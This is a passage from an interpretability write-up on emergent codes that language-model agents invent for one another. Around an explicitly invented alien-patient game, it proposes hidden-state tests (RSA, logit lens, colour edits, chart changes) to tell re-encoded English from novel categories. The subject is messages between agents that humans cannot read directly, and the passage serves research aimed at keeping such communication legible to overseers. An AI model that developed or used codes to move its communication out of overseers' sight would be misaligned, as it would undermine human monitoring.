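No study seems to have analysed the hidden states behind a text code that language-model agents invented themselves. *From Signals to Structure* used a closed model, so its measures come from messages and choices. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* used open models but ran them through APIs and analysed their messages and prompts. Carmeli and colleagues measured accuracy, length and new words. GlossoGen's main findings concern the structure of the messages and the conditions in which they arise. The Emergence percentages depend on what people could understand.

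The nearest results come from other settings, so they don't establish how a model handles shorthand that it has worked out with a partner. Fang and Marks could often recover English from the hidden states of a model that reasoned in a cipher, but they had taught it the cipher. Gazzaev and colleagues studied vectors that they had trained agents to exchange for particular tasks, and their first attempts to reuse a trained channel on a different task brought no detectable benefit.

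### A constructed example

The following experiment is invented, but researchers could run it with existing open-weight models. Two copies of one model play a version of the alien-patient game. A patient has one of four colours and makes one of four sounds, and the 16 kinds of patient fall into four groups:

| | hum | click | hiss | buzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **yellow** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
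| **green** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **blue** | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Patients in the same group always need the same treatment. In each round, the doctor reads the message and then sees a chart that gives the treatment for every kind of patient. The chart matches treatments to groups differently each time, so a message cannot simply name a treatment. The agents may discuss their results after each round.

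Two codes would allow perfect play. A colour-and-sound code re-encodes English, with one character for the colour and one for the sound, so a red patient that hums might be "q7" and a blue one "z7". A group code has a single character for each group, so "@" might cover red patients that hum, yellow ones that buzz, green ones that hiss and blue ones that click. The doctor can look up any of the four in the chart. English has no word for this category, though it could describe it by listing the members. Pressure to be brief favours the group code.

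With only 16 kinds of patient, a table of patients and messages would reveal which code the agents use. Hidden states become more useful when situations are too varied to list or when agents have several expressions for the same thing. The small example has the advantage that we can work out what each code predicts:

| Test | Colour-and-sound code | Group code |
|---|---|---|
| RSA score between code and English | Close to that of two English wordings | About −0.41 in the ideal case |
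| Logit lens | The patient's own colour and sound | No words that fit all the patients |
| Changing red to blue in the hidden state | The treatment for the blue patient | No consistent change |
| New chart based only on colour | 100% correct | 25% correct |

#### Recording the states

The analyst saves the conversation at a point where the agents reliably succeed, then replays all 16 patients from there. The doctor gets either the coded message or an English paraphrase, such as "The patient is red and hums". Both versions end with the same full stop, where the analyst records the doctor's hidden state at every layer. The chart comes later in the input, so it cannot affect this state. The doctor should not write any reasoning before the full stop, since a written translation would put the English words into the input.

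Repeating this with 20 saved conversations gives 320 recordings for each wording. The analyst can then average over the conversations to get one state for each kind of patient, which reduces the influence of details such as the colour of the previous patient.

#### Comparing the similarity structures

The 16 patients form 120 pairs. In an idealised English arrangement, two patients are more similar if they share a colour or a sound, which is true of 48 pairs. For a group code, two patients are more similar if they share a group, which is true of 24 pairs. No pair belongs to both sets, because each colour and each sound occurs only once in a group. The rank correlation between the two arrangements is

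(120 × 0 − 48 × 24) / √(48 × 72 × 24 × 96) = −0.41.

Real hidden states will be less tidy, so the analyst should also compare two English paraphrases with each other, such as "The patient is red and hums" and "It hums and glows red". The RSA score between the paraphrases indicates how high a score the code could reach if it were re-encoded English.

A high score could still come from spelling. The messages "q7" and "q2" share a character, so their states may be similar even in a model that has not learned what "q" means. Replaying the messages without the earlier conversation would reveal this effect of spelling. The analyst can also replace each message throughout the saved conversation with an unrelated string, so that messages about patients of the same colour no longer share a character. If the doctor still chooses the right treatments and the score remains high, the similarity comes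 from what the messages mean. If the doctor can no longer follow the code, the check is inconclusive.

#### Reading the states with a lens

For the colour-and-sound code, a logit lens should show "red" more strongly after "q7" than after "z7" in the same conversation. Comparing messages within one conversation matters because "red" may score highly just from having appeared often.

With the group code, the lens might still return clear English words. The doctor could think of each group as one typical member and always represent "@" as "red, hum". That reading would describe the patient correctly in only one case out of four, so the analyst has to compare the words with the actual patients, even when the lens gives the same plausible answer every time.

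The English paraphrases show whether the lens suits the layer.

#### Changing the colour

To test whether the doctor uses an English concept of colour, the analyst can measure the difference between blue and red using only the paraphrases:

*h*′ = *h* + (average state for blue − average state for red),

where *h* is the doctor's state after "q7". With the colour-and-sound code, the doctor should now choose the treatment that the current chart gives for a blue patient that hums. The doctor can also refer back to the character "q", so the edit has to cover every position in the message.

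The same edit should work on the English paraphrase. If it doesn't, the edit is not a valid test of the code. Edits of the same size in other directions provide a control.

A doctor that represents group 1 as "red, hum" could respond to this edit as if the code were re-encoded English. But the sender would be using "@" for four kinds of patient, so the message would mean different things to the two agents. The analyst would then know how each agent treats the code, but not how to classify it.

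#### Changing the task

The last test does not need hidden states. The analyst replays the old messages but gives the doctor a chart on which treatment depends only on colour. If the messages convey colour and sound, the doctor can still treat everyone correctly. If they convey only the group, the doctor will be right 25% of the time, because each group contains one patient of each colour. This test takes less work than the others and is a good one to run first.

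However, success with the new chart does not prove that the code is re-encoded English, because a code with 16 unrelated messages, one for each kind of patient, would also let the doctor identify the colour. The colour edit is more informative because it tests whether the doctor represents red and blue the same way after a coded message as after an English one.

Some combinations of results would be ambiguous. If the similarity structures match but the colour edit has no effect, the doctor's states may contain English concepts that the doctor does not use. If the edit works for colour but not for sound, the code may combine a re-encoded word with a new category. A null result is also hard to interpret if the doctor often chooses the wrong treatment before any edit, since it may not have learned the code.

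### Practical limits

When the models' weights are frozen, the meaning of an invented code exists only in the agents' prompts. In the constructed example, the doctor cannot interpret "q7" without the earlier conversation. An analyst who has the messages but not the full prompts cannot reproduce the hidden states. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, successful pairs could still communicate without their record of recent rounds, but only because the optimisers had written the code into the agents' instructions.

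Agents may also keep notes about their code, which could save an analyst much of this work, but the notes can be uninformative. In *From Signals to Structure*, the researchers hoped some agents would record general rules, such as which position conveyed colour. Instead, by round 30 the notes had become reminders to reuse codes that had worked, and they hardly changed afterwards.

A code can also change during the recording. In the same study, agents with a private notebook were right 77% of the time in rounds 101 to 150 but 65% in the next 50. If "q" meant red early and blue later, averaging its hidden states over all rounds would give a mixture that matched neither meaning. Using only a short period leaves little data, since each of the eight objects is the target about six times in 50 rounds. Replaying every test input from one saved round avoids both problems, and repeating the analysis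 from several saved rounds would show how the code changed.

The hardest limit to overcome is access to the models' hidden states. GlossoGen's codes required strong models, and many of the strongest are closed. Because weaker models can learn an existing code, researchers could let closed models invent one, have an open-weight model learn it from examples, and test whether that model can replace the original receiver. If it can, its hidden states would show one way a model can understand the code well enough to play.

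However, Carmeli and colleagues' results suggest that copies of the same model can rely on shared tendencies that another model lacks. A learner from a different model family might instead translate the code into English. An analyst could then find re-encoded English in the learner's hidden states even if the inventors used categories of their own. Using learners from several families would help show which parts of the interpretation depend on the learner, but it would not reveal the inventors' hidden states.
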